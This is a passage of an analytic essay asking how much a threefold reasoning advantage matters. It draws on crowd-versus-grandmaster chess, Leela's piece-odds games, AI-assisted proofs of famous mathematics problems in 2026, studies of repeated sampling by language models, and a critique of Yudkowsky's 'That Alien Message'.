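In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two moves. A majority of 101 voters is then right 98% of the time. Even if each person's chance is only 51%, a majority of 100,000 is almost certain to be right, because independent errors largely cancel. But if each person's chance is 40%, the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it more likely to be wrong.

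The natural move is often bad in the positions that decide games. If one player in ten sees the right move and the other nine all prefer the same mistake, then in a vote of 16,000 people the right move gets 1,600 votes and the mistake gets 14,400. A strong opponent can steer the game towards such positions. The Spectator credits Anand with choosing an unclear opening that gave the crowd plenty of chances to make mistakes.

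Errors can be a problem even when they only partly overlap. Suppose that *n* players each estimate how good a position is, and the crowd takes the average. If the correlation between any two players' errors is *ρ*, the average is as accurate as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent players. With a correlation of 0.1, ten players are worth about five independent ones, and 143,000 are worth ten.

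A 2024 game at a technology conference in Lisbon gives a rough idea of how well a crowd chooses without discussion. World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more than 106,000 people had 30 seconds to choose among three moves. According to World Chess' *Hans Niemann vs. You*, the chess program Stockfish suggested the moves, each at a different level of strength. The crowd chose the grandmaster-level move almost half the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. Its opponent, the grandmaster Hans Niemann, won in 71 moves.

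Discussion can succeed where voting fails, because only one person has to see the right move. That person can post the line of play, and others can check that it works. People could check each line in Krush's tree this way. With enough discussion, the 1,600 people who see the right move might persuade the other 14,400.

Coaches can also influence people who never read the arguments. *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, by Dane Mattson (Fischwitsch), who coached the crowd against Carlsen, describes how the team agreed in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves so that its members could vote early for a sound move and attract later voters to it. This did not always work. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, by TarjeiJS, Mattson says that "capturing fever" took hold of the voters in the game against Rozman, and the team discussion couldn't stop them from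 exchanging pieces. One good move in that game won by only 17 votes.

Chess.com has since hidden the votes from each player until that player has voted. This makes the voters more independent, which should help if most of them are right. But Chess.com's *Julien Song Takes On The World Starting May 4* (2026) says the change has brought the crowd's strength closer to the average of its members. The article gives no figures, though the effect is plausible because weaker players can no longer use the vote totals to follow the coaches and stronger members.

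So the crowds' best play probably owed more to a few strong analysts and the people who followed them than to the number of votes. A well-organised team can perhaps hold a world champion to a threefold advantage, but a crowd that only votes can lose to an international master.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players have long made unequal games fair by having the stronger player start without one of the pieces. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, runs versions of its chess program, Leela, that play people with this handicap.

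Leela's lead over people is much more than threefold. The best chess programs are rated around 3600 on lists for programs, about 800 points, or four triplings, above Carlsen. The comparison is rough because programs seldom play people without a handicap.

In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela by six wins to two when it played without a knight. That December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one game and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes Leela's improvement to a neural network trained specially for such games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, later lost heavily when Leela played without a knight and was surprised to lose when it played without a rook too, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

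In the table, bullet means about a minute per player, blitz three to five minutes, and classical an hour or more. Leela plays at blitz speed or faster, even in the classical games.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time limit | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, 2024 | Mostly blitz | 10 | 30% |
| Knight | Liang, 2024 | Mostly blitz | 14 | 68% |
| Knight | Benjamin, 2025 | Classical | 8 | 44% |
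| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Blitz | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166, 2025 | Classical | 31 | 71% |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | 34 | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | not stated | 50% |

Leela's 75% against top-50 grandmasters means that it has three-to-one odds against them in blitz, even when it starts without a rook. The classical games at rook odds took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money to make people play seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela kept the positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. The players who beat it all had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish,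 and won by finding ways to simplify the game.

More time helps people a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that playing at classical instead of blitz speed improves a strong player's results by about 600 rating points at rook odds, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess. The blitz limit in these games gives each player a little over four minutes for a 40-move game, and the classical limit gives 110 minutes. That is 25 times as long, or almost three triplings, so each tripling of thinking time is worth roughly 170 to 200 points. In chess, thinking three times as fast is therefore nearly the same advantage as having threefold odds of winning, and an opponent can cancel it by taking three times as long. The calculation is approximate because the figure of 600 compares results against very different groups of players.

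A large enough handicap can outweigh Leela's greater skill. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two time limits, with three minutes each and an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. With more time, weaker players could probably have won. The project estimates that a fair classical match requires a person rated about 2600 if Leela starts without a knight, about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and perhaps 2000 if it starts without both knights.

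Threefold odds, a gap of 191 rating points, can also be expressed in pieces. For the largest handicaps, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) equates a point of material with roughly 70 rating points, which makes the gap worth 2.7 points of material, a little less than a knight. Material counts for more at classical speed. There, going from knight odds to rook odds, an extra handicap the project values at about one pawn, lowers the rating a person needs by about 200 points. A threefold advantage might therefore make up for a missing knight in a fast game but only for a missing pawn in a slow one.

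Leela wins these games only because its opponents make mistakes. A person who played perfectly would win every game in which Leela started a rook down. From the normal starting position, chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so no player, however intelligent, could expect to beat an opponent who made no mistakes.

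## Open problems in mathematics

Unlike a chess player, a mathematician can undo a wrong step and try another. Mathematics also needs no laboratory and little equipment, so physical constraints limit it less than they limit almost any other research. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These results give some evidence of what better or faster thinking can add to the work of a whole profession.

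### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a capable person finds the right way forward at each step half the time. A system with three times the odds at each step finds it 75% of the time. Such a system is much stronger than one with three times the odds of completing the whole proof. The number of people needed to match the stronger system depends on how soon they can tell that a step was wrong.

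If people can test each step before starting the next, two of them match the system, as they would on a single question. One person also finishes the proof eventually, after an average of two tries per step, or 40 in total. The system averages one and a third tries per step, or about 27 in total.

Now suppose that nobody can test anything until the end. All 20 steps have to be right the first time, and the chances of that are

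person: 0.5^20, about one in a million

system: 0.75^20, about one in 315

About 3,300 people would each have to work independently on a complete proof to give the same chance that at least one succeeds. Proofs with occasional checks fall in between.

| Steps between checks | Person gets through | System gets through | People needed to match the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 2 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% | 9 |
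| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% | about 60 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.32% | about 3,300 |

The number of people needed to match the system's chance of success grows by half with each additional unchecked step. At 57 steps, that number would exceed the world's population, but the system itself would succeed less than once in ten million attempts. At 20 steps, an even chance of at least one success takes about 220 independent attempts by the system, or about 727,000 by people.

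The figure of 3,300 also depends on the steps being hard. If a person gets each step right 90% of the time, about five people match the system over 20 unchecked steps.

All these figures assume that people fail independently. Suppose instead that 40% of problems need an idea that nobody with the usual training would think of, and that a person solves five in six of the rest. Each person still solves half of all problems, but two people together solve only 58%, and no group, however large, solves more than 60%. The system can reach 75% only if it can solve some of the problems that everyone in the group misses, and it might miss them too if it learned from the same textbooks.

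A better thinker may also need fewer steps. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI slightly above human level, illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can find the fly's total distance by adding up its shorter and shorter trips as an infinite series, which takes about five steps. A shortcut takes two steps: the cyclists meet after an hour, and the fly covers 15 miles in that time. Someone with an even chance of getting each unchecked step right would succeed 3% of the time with five steps and 25% of the time with two. Tripling the odds at each of the five steps would raise the 3% to 24%, slightly less than the shortcut does.

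### What mathematicians can check

A mathematician can usually check whether a lemma (an intermediate result) is true, but may not know whether it helps to prove the theorem until the proof is complete.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far computer checking of proofs has come. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function within a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

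Nobody could read that much in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the library's version of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran similar checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

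It was much harder to tell in advance that anyone was close to proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

An intermediate result can split one long stretch of unchecked reasoning into two shorter ones. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One of them, which OpenAI also verified in Lean, proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a sliver that narrows to nothing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who calls the proof an intermediate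 result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had not expected there to be a result they could check partway to the hypothesis, so finding one was part of the discovery.

### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins on 6 October, with a method from OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and look for a situation in the real problem where the same tricks would work. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested linking a certain construction into a chain whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study, whereas a human mathematician would think of a short chain. Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of the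 theory of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the fields involved.

This suggests that Alpöge contributed most to the choice of direction, where checking is hardest, and that Claude contributed technical skill, knowledge of more fields and some surprising ideas. But Alpöge is the only witness, and works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody has published an attempt by the same model without Alpöge, or with a less expert mathematician in Alpöge's place, so it isn't clear how much of the success depended on an exceptional person.

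The length of the first version is a poor measure of how much thinking the theorem required. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the shorter version proves the same five theorems. Rewriting a proof is easier than finding it, because the person rewriting it already knows that the approach works and can check each change against a finished example.

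### Ten thousand agents and two mathematicians

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer as one of its Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that such a flow can break down.

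OpenAI ran an unreleased model as roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026). The agents took 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) on this problem alone, according to the announcement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). If all 10,000 worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person working 2,000 hours a year would put in over 440 years.

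Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, had meanwhile spent almost a year on closely related problems, with a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. A system three times as fast would have cut their year to four months. OpenAI's agents took less than four days on a problem of this kind, about a hundredth of the time, but they put in far more total effort.

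The comparison is imperfect because the two teams' proofs and some of their exact results differ. OpenAI also began only after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Such a rumour can help even if it contains no mathematics, because someone who knows that a problem is solvable has more reason to keep going after a failed attempt. OpenAI says it did not look at the pair's data, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

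### Local smoothing and Kakeya

Human mathematicians had advanced one dimension at a time on another famous problem, the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. If he is right, two other central conjectures are also true, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction.

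Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. An OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the key to the proof was a new auxiliary differential equation.

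People had made progress on these problems and might have reached the general result in time. But they had needed six years to get from one special case to the next, and one new construction covered all dimensions at once. That seems more like the shortcut in the fly puzzle than faster progress by the old method. People may have been able to find the construction too, though specialists who had spent years on the subject had not.

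### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Individual successes can mislead, because companies choose which ones to announce. A fairer method is to fix a list of problems first, then count how many have been solved. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did this in August with existing lists, such as David Hilbert's from 1900 and Ben Green's recent list of 100, but called the measure crude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them.

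Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The average over those 34 years was below one a year, compared with an annual rate of 64 in the recent six months. If results grew in proportion to the number of mathematicians, the profession would have had to be at least 68 times its size to match that rate. Too few people have the talent and training for that, so these results as a group fail the test of replaceability by numbers, which includes a time limit, though they might pass without one.

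Counting mentions favors problems that have been open for a long time, and one proof can settle several entries, as the proof of local smoothing did for related problems. But both biases also affect the earlier decades, so they are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The AI systems in this count exceed people by much more than a factor of three in speed, breadth of reading and number of copies at work. The count shows that a large combined advantage can outpace the whole profession, but not that a threefold advantage could.

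### Better ideas, more attempts, wider knowledge or more speed

The AI systems don't seem to do best at finding counterexamples. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues find almost the same AI share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372 (21%). If the systems had succeeded mainly by making many attempts, one would expect counterexamples to be their strongest area, since a single example can disprove a general claim and is often easy to recognise. However, these shares are only weak evidence against the importance of attempts, because a system can also generate and test thousands of arguments for a general proof.

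Stronger evidence comes from how little computing each result took. The October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That rules out thousands of agents working on a typical problem, though the zero-free strip took more than the standard procedure. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about eleven times that estimate, which is still little compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

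OpenAI spent roughly $2,000 on tokens to find ten results with an internal version of its Astra model, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. If that guess is right, the ten results cost between $40,000 and $200,000, including failed attempts.

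Wider knowledge clearly helped. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". In May, an OpenAI model had solved a problem of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood and colleagues found very similar ideas in the literature, which the model had not credited. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, without special software for searching through proof strategies.

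People had overlooked existing knowledge before. Thomas Bloom's website lists Erdős's problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of those had been solved years earlier and people had only rediscovered the solutions.

Whether the AI results also contain better ideas is disputed. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the originality of the zero-free strip. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that all 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to new uses once they understood them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Seeing that two known methods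 fit together is an idea, and a person who knows only one of the methods can't have it.

Second Thoughts describes two possible worlds. In one, progress depends on a long series of small successes, and a superintelligent researcher might be only three times as productive as a person. In the other, people routinely miss breakthroughs that existing knowledge already permits, and such a researcher might be a thousand times as productive. The mathematics of 2026 fits the second description better, at least for problems where existing methods were enough.

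The record doesn't show how much of OpenAI's progress came from a better model and how much came from more attempts. OpenAI had also tried the Millennium Prize problems when it found its ten earlier results, but it failed to solve any. In September it solved one, after improving the model and running thousands of agents. To learn which change mattered more, someone would have to give the weaker model as many attempts as it could use on the same problem.

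### Letting a weaker model try again

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) ran this kind of experiment on easier problems with older models, allowing up to 10,000 attempts at each task. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each bug, it produced at least one successful fix for 56%. The best system at the time, which was built on stronger models, fixed 43% in a single attempt.

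Making more attempts worked, but inefficiently. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing each fault, five attempts would have been enough to reach 56%. The model needed 250 because it fixed some faults easily and failed on others almost every time.

The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. The weaker Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts.

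The software tasks came with tests to check whether a fix worked. On a set of mathematics questions without such tests, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts for more than 95% of the questions. But selecting an answer by majority vote or with a second model as judge gave the correct one only about 40% of the time, and increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 hardly helped.

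Imperfect tests also limit what repeated attempts can achieve. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programming tasks whose standard tests miss some errors. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the tests but were still wrong. More attempts can't lower that error rate, so on these tasks no number of attempts by a weak enough model could match one attempt by a strong one. Lean largely removes this problem for proofs, so mathematics is one of the fields where repeated attempts should work best. The formal statement must still mean what mathematicians think it means, which is why two of the four criteria for the Riemann proof concern the statement.

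Researchers have also studied what reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, adds to a model. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original versions solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. In these experiments, then, training made the models more likely to solve problems they could already sometimes solve, an advantage that more attempts can replace. But in *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried.

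The two findings don't contradict each other. Some improvements multiply odds that were already above zero, as in the Rasch model, and others make it possible to solve problems that previously had no chance of being solved. A single attempt isn't enough to tell which kind of improvement occurred, because both raise the score.

### The burden of knowledge

Each generation of human mathematicians has more to learn before it can add anything, a difficulty that AI systems largely escape. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge and tested it on American patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He found that inventors' age at first patent was rising by 0.6 or 0.7 years per decade, and that inventors were becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. In later work, he found that the age at which people produce Nobel-winning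 research and great inventions had risen by about six years over the twentieth century.

Rising ages and larger teams could have other causes, such as funding rules. The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a more direct test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of Soviet work. They responded by dividing the new knowledge among more people. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams afterwards grew more in areas where Soviet mathematicians had been strong than in areas where they had been weak.

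A mathematician who knows three times as many fields can combine them in far more than three times as many ways. The standard classification divides mathematics into 63 fields, which form 1,953 pairs. A mathematician who knows three fields well knows three pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 651 such mathematicians. If each knew nine fields, they would know 36 pairs each, and 55 mathematicians might be enough. The gap is larger for problems that need three fields at once, because nine fields contain 84 combinations of three and three fields contain only one.

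There are many more than 651 mathematicians, so for any pair of fields somebody probably knows both. But that person has to find the right problem and recognise it. Sauer had used the trick several times, but someone still had to try it on problems far from Sauer's usual work. A system that has read everything can try it on all of them. A team can do the same only if its members explain their fields to one another well enough to notice which methods fit which problems.

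### Exceptional people or many ordinary ones

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science has progressed largely through "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". If that is true, a large number of ordinary experts can replace a few brilliant ones. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this idea in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) and argued against it. They found that even physicists whose own work drew little notice mostly cited a small group of eminent colleagues, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in several sciences, where highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more than ordinary papers do.

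Citations are an imperfect measure of what people contributed. Scientists tend to cite famous names and often leave out the instrument maker or the person who ruled out a wrong hypothesis. A citation also can't show what would have happened without the cited person.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The stars had been valuable to their teams, but others could advance the field without them, sometimes with ideas they had held back while the star was alive.

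The evidence for exceptional talent is stronger in mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, 2020) followed participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The encouragement and contacts that a medal brings at 18 may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

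The Fields Medal rewards being first, but someone else might have reached the same result soon afterwards. Second Thoughts cites Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein as people whose talent made the difference. Darwin is a poor example, because Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection before Darwin published it. Einstein's general relativity is a better one, since no observation at the time urgently required it. The essay also predicts diminishing returns from putting a million copies of Einstein on one project, where they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

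A threefold lead would not necessarily be decisive, even if a few exceptional people do most of the important mathematics. Among Wright's law students, threefold odds amounted to a lead of about one standard deviation. Olympiad gold medallists are much further than that above ordinary mathematicians in the skills the contest measures. A system with three times the odds of a capable mathematician would therefore be more like a good colleague than a genius. A system with three times the odds of the best living mathematician would be much harder to replace, because so few people are that good.

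### What is left when thinking is fast

Proofs are hard to find mainly because there are so many possibilities to try, and good judgement about which ones to try helps far more than extra computing power. But Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms, and that others have proofs too long for anyone to write down.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the local smoothing proof and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. Computers had already checked every line of the original proof, but the guide's second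 draft, two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

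## Finding physical laws from few observations

Physics, unlike mathematics, depends on observation, and reasoning can't supply facts that the observations leave out. But people may overlook much of what their observations imply. If they do, a more intelligent system could find new laws in existing data.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, argues that people overlook nearly all the information in their observations. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars brighten and dim, one each second, spelling out a binary message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 4.2 million bits have arrived, and a second batch starts ten years later. Each batch encodes a picture of another universe. The first picture leaves physicists with two main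 theories, the second rules one of them out, and the third forces a major revision of the other. By the fifth, the physicists know almost exactly what to expect. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and test the students' theories on the other 224.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that a huge team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. Even two frames are slightly too few if the team relies on the apple's motion, because it takes three positions to calculate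 one acceleration and a fourth to check that the acceleration is constant.

The physicists in the story are gifted people who have ten years to think about each picture. Yudkowsky says our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had that long per picture. The story is therefore about how much thinking goes into each observation, and many people can do a lot of it. A system that thinks three times as fast as one person can do only three times as much.

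### What the webcam cannot record

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary information. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*² = 6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

With no other forces, the gravity between two apples would move each one 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the mass. If a webcam spreads 1,000 pixels over a metre, one pixel covers a millimetre, which is about 750,000 times that distance. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as this gravity does. Filming for longer might not help, because two apples side by side also change the flow of air, which could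 draw them together as gravity would.

To someone who knew nothing of the Earth, the video would even seem to count against Newton's law of gravity, since the apples fall side by side and not towards each other. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10^25 times as massive as an apple. A simpler explanation is that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating rocket. Even a system that guessed the Earth was there could not tell how gravity changes with distance, because over a one-metre fall gravity strengthens by only about 3 parts in 10 million under Newton's inverse-square law, and about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law.

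Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a housing to keep out draughts. As titotal points out, such an experiment has to be done deliberately.

Telling Einstein from Newton is harder still. At the Earth's surface, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's law are of the order of

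*gR* / *c*² = 9.8 × 6.4 × 10^6 / (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 7 × 10^−10

where *g* is the acceleration of a falling object, *R* the Earth's radius and *c* the speed of light. That is 7 parts in 10 billion. Three frames at 30 frames per second span a fifteenth of a second, during which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres. The correction comes to 0.015 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. A perfect camera would not help much either, because slightly stronger gravity looks the same as a slightly heavier Earth.

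The webcam frames show different objects falling at the same rate, as they would appear to do in an accelerating rocket. Einstein built general relativity on this equivalence, and a very good thinker might get the same idea from the frames. But the simplest theories that fit the frames also have everything fall at the same rate, so this observation doesn't favor general relativity over them.

### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

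A monkey at a typewriter could type the equations of Newtonian gravity, titotal remarks, without having deduced them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes the difference exact:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames if Einstein is right / probability of the frames if Newton is right)

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

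The three uncompressed frames, at 640 by 480 pixels each, contain 22 million bits of raw data. Yudkowsky notes that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's law, and that each extra bit halves its initial odds. It would start at odds of about one to 10^30, and 100 bits of evidence favoring it over Newton's law could make up the difference, but none of the bits in the frames provides such evidence.

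Yudkowsky's claim is therefore defensible if it only means that general relativity would be on the system's list. A system that wrote down every short theory would have it on the list before seeing a single frame. The list can still help the system choose what to measure. *The Apple Falls the Slowest from the Tree* explains that, in general relativity, the apple falls because time runs more slowly lower down. A clock one metre below another loses about one part in 10^16. In 2010 physicists measured this effect, which no amount of webcam footage could reveal, using two atomic clocks a third of a metre apart in height.

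titotal's own illustrations add a further difficulty. The apple and the grass in them are computer graphics, and the software behind them uses neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A system that confidently deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures what data could reveal against a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It weights every computer program that prints the observations so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, as the Legg-Hutter score does. It then predicts the next observation by comparing the total weight of the programs that print each possible continuation.

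Suppose the observations are 010101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so the method gives a 64 in 65 chance that the next digit is 0. If a 1 appears, the method discards the shorter program.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. If the process behind the observations takes *K* bits to describe, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to no more than about 0.35 × *K*, however long the observations continue. For a law of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 350, even over trillions of predictions. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will find the right explanation. As long as Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels, the method can keep ranking Newton's higher without its predictions being any less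 accurate.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing another digit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them, so the exact weights can't be calculated. A computer could in principle run a version limited to short programs, each cut off after a fixed time, but even this is impractical. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and a computer that tested 10^18 of them per second would need 80,000 years. With three times the computing power, it would need 27,000 years. Yudkowsky calls the method "only a formalism" and uses it to argue that the limit lies far above human ability. That may well be right, but a system with a threefold advantage might get only slightly closer to that limit than a person does.

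### Nine times the data for three times the precision

Measurement errors set a limit that better reasoning cannot remove. If each measurement has an independent random error of typical size *σ*, the average of *n* measurements has an error of about

*σ* / √*n*

Averaging nine times as many measurements makes the error three times smaller. Suppose each video clip locates the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre. Reducing the error to 0.015 nanometres, the size of Einstein's correction, would take about 44 trillion clips. At one clip per second, filming them would take 1.4 million years. This assumes that all errors are random. If the lens distorts every image in the same way, averaging doesn't remove the distortion.

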